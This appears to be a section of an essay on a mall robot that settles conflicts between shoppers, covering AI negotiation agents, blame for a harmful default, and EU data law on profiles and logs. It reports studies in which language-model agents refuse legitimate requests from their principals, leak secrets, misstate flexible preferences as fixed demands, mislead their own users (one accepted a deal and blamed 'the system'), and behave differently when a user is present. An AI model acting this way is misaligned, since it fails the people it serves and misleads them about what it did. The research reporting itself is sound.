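Mediators serve both sides of a dispute without representing either. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a buyer and a seller each divide 100 points among the issues to show what matters to them. The mediator, a human or a language model, sees both sets of preferences and decides after every message whether to step in. The buyer and seller still have to accept the deal themselves, whereas the mall robot decides for its users. That makes the robot's role closer to an arbitrator's, and we expect an arbitrator to be impartial and to follow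 the agreed procedure.

The robot that Reichert and colleagues designed can meet that standard fairly easily, because its test is a subtraction, which is not biased toward pleasing anyone. A language model in the same role might meet it less easily.

### Divided loyalty in language models

Most of the evidence concerns agents that represent one principal in conversations with someone else. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the other side probes for secrets or applies pressure. In one scenario, an agent is selling a used car for someone who would accept as little as $12,000 but wants to keep that private. A disloyal agent might reveal the figure, accept $11,500 under pressure, or mention that the owner is eager to sell. An agent can also fail by refusing reasonable requests from its own principal.

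Each model faced 36 scenarios under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, one failed in 46%, and three failed in 54% to 75%. The worst three rarely leaked anything, but they refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations, compared with 14% for the best nine.

Prompting models to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger helped some of them, but it also made the agent mistake its principal for the stranger in 9 of 12 test conversations. Labelling each message with the role of the person the agent was addressing reduced this to 3. A robot that serves both Alice and Bob couldn't use this label, because each of them is both a principal and the other side.

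Li and Shi found no method that achieved both few leaks and few refusals, and they suspect the trade-off is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, at least for keeping confidences. In their access-control test, where one model serves several people, GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on utility. But the test used an explicit list of who could see what, which is simpler than bargaining.

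Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental. They trained smaller models with a reward of U − 0.5L, where U is progress on the user's task and L is the share of private facts that an opponent can recover, weighted by how harmful each one is. The training cut leaks per response by 31 to 44 percentage points. But their opponent starts without the private facts. A robot that argues for both users already has both users' private facts, so these results don't show whether it would use one person's secrets against that person.

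An agent's behaviour can also depend on whether its user is present. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In half of them, neither side had a user present, and each agent worked from a written description of what its user wanted. In the other half, one side had a simulated user whom its agent could consult and who had to approve any deal.

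Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% without a user. One user described a target as "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false claims or invented urgency, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%.

The agents misled or pressured their own users too. The researchers ran two further versions with a less active user:

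| User's involvement | Change in payout | Misconduct towards own user |
|---|---|---|
| Only replies such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Gives guidance at the start, then passive | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

A user who gave no guidance gained nothing, and their agent still sometimes misled them. In one run, the agent told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". The misconduct didn't earn the agents more. Its rate ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

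The user's presence may not explain all of this, because agents working without the user received the user's preferences in writing, while the other agents had to ask for them. An agent can't mislead an absent user, so the last column has no baseline. The users were themselves language models.

If the effect on payouts carries over to a shared assistant, the person who stays and talks to it will do better than the one who leaves it to decide. But Pan and colleagues gave each side a separate agent, and nobody seems to have tested one model bargaining for both. Until someone does, it makes sense to have ordinary software compare the claims and to use the language model only to talk to people.

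### Responsibility for one bad decision

In one variant, Alice is in a hurry but has no child with her, and Bob is elderly and needs heart tablets within 15 minutes. Bob leaves the app's question about being "in urgency" blank because he thinks it means being late for something. Alice leads 3 to 2 by her grades and Bob leads 4 to 3 by his, so the negotiation deadlocks. The robot stays with Alice because she came first, and Bob reaches the pharmacy too late and needs an ambulance.

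At least four parties could have prevented this:

| Who | What they did | What would have helped Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Wrote "in urgency" without saying what counts | A clearer question, so that he scores 2 + 3 = 5 by Alice's grades |
| Operator | Chose first come, first served for deadlocks | A default that calls a guard |
| Alice | Gave elderly people a 2 | A grade of 4, which beats her own 3 |
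| Bob | Left the box blank | Ticking it |

Each change would have been enough on its own to cause the outcome, so asking who caused it doesn't settle who should answer for it. It is more useful to ask who could have foreseen the problem and had the power to fix it.

Alice is the least responsible. She gave an honest opinion about elderly people in general, months before she met Bob, and could not have known that it would decide his case. If users thought they might be blamed for their grades, many would give everyone a 5. Bob could have ticked the box, but he misread a vague question while worried about his heart.

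The designers and the mall that operates the robot should both answer for the result. The designers chose the wording and could have tested it on people of Bob's age. The mall chose the default, could see how often it applied, and could have arranged for a guard to step in. The mall should be the first to answer to Bob, because he dealt with the mall and may not know who built the robot. It can then take up the wording with the designers.

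Profiles make it easy to avoid this conclusion. The mall could tell Bob that the robot only followed the values and facts that users had supplied, which would be accurate but misleading. Reichert and colleagues want to give users "explicit agency" over the robot's ethics, but users can set six grades and have no control over the list, the arithmetic or the default.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology at the person's expense. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators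 and pilots.

In the mall, the obvious candidate is a guard whose job description includes supervising ten robots, but who sees only a map of their locations. Alice is another candidate. Pilots and plant operators at least have training and know they are in charge, but she may not know that her grade affected anyone.

Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes that institutions such as police forces publish their priorities in a standard, machine-readable form, so that others can test a system against them before anyone buys it. A mall could do the same with its list of dispositions and its default rule. The proposal is untested, but it would at least make the operator's choices visible before something went wrong.

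### What the law says about profiles and records

Bob's complaint depends on evidence, but the robot's privacy rules require it to delete the loser's data as soon as the negotiation ends, even though the loser is the person most likely to complain. Without the data, the mall can't tell whether Bob left a box blank, the software dropped his answer, or Alice lied about being in a hurry.

EU law gives the mall good reasons to delete this data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing several sensitive kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. These include health data, which the regulation defines as covering both mental and physical health. Health conditions and crowd anxiety clearly qualify, and so will most disabilities. The mall would most likely rely on the exception for explicit consent, which the user can withdraw at any time.

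Article 9 also covers data that reveal "religious or philosophical beliefs". The regulation doesn't define these beliefs, so it is uncertain whether they include a grade of 4 for elderly people. One opinion about queues may not count, but a full profile of how someone weighs age, disability and illness in malls, hospitals and airports looks much more like a moral outlook. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Grades might reveal a health condition this way, if people with crowd anxiety tend to grade it higher than others do. A careful operator would treat the whole profile as sensitive.

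The GDPR also bars organisations from keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires, which favours deletion. But they must also be able to show that they complied with the rules, and they may process even sensitive data when this is necessary to bring or defend a legal claim. So the GDPR doesn't force the mall to destroy everything within seconds.

Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Waiting a few minutes for directions surely doesn't qualify, but missing a flight or essential medicine might. Where the main exceptions apply, such as explicit consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Bob would struggle to contest a decision if nobody could reconstruct what happened.

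The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules on records, but mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, including by overriding or stopping them, and the organisations using them must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay them.

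Guiding shoppers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although emergency patient triage is. The negotiation software may not count as AI under the Act, whose introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A robot that learned its users' grades from feedback would be in a different legal position. Recognising emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, is on the high-risk list, so a robot that inferred distress or crowd anxiety from someone's face could fall under the stricter rules, which it would avoid by asking users instead.

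### Keeping enough for an appeal

The simplest compromise is to record the rule and the outcome without the profile, as Ng's station robot does. The mall robot could record the time, the software version, whether the profiles agreed and whether it used the default. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system. These logs generally wouldn't need to include everyone's profile.

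Bob could learn from such a log that the default decided his case, and the mall could see whether deadlocks were common enough to justify paying for a guard. But the log wouldn't reveal the blank box, because the entry would look the same if the software had lost his answer. It also wouldn't show whether elderly shoppers lose more often, unless the mall recorded users' ages. If the log also included both scores, a reviewer could check the final subtraction, but not the facts and grades behind it.

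Auditors can check the software without any real user's data by running invented profiles through the version named in the log and comparing the results with the published rule. This would catch many programming errors, but not a mistake in the data about Bob.

The robot could send each user a receipt with their own grades and conditions, and keep only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the receipt. Bob could then show the mall a receipt with the urgency box blank, and the fingerprint would prove that he hadn't edited it. But six grades from 1 to 5 and six yes-or-no conditions allow only 15,625 × 64 = 1,000,000 combinations, so a computer could quickly try them all and recover the user's answers from the fingerprint. Adding a long random number that appears only on the user's receipt prevents this.

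Receipts solve only part of the problem, because Alice's grades and conditions also affected the result. She may have deleted her receipt, and she has no reason to share it to support a stranger's complaint.

The robot could instead encrypt both profiles and send them to an independent reviewer, who would open them only after a complaint and delete them after, say, two weeks. Only this option would reliably let someone check the whole decision. The reviewer could tell Bob whether the robot had applied the rule correctly without showing him Alice's profile, so he would have to trust the reviewer about her half of the calculation. Keeping the profiles also creates a store of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse, and the mall would have to tell users about it when they register. For most conflicts in a mall, where the loser waits a few minutes, a log and a receipt are probably enough.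 The sealed copy is easier to justify in a hospital, or at an airport where someone may miss a flight.
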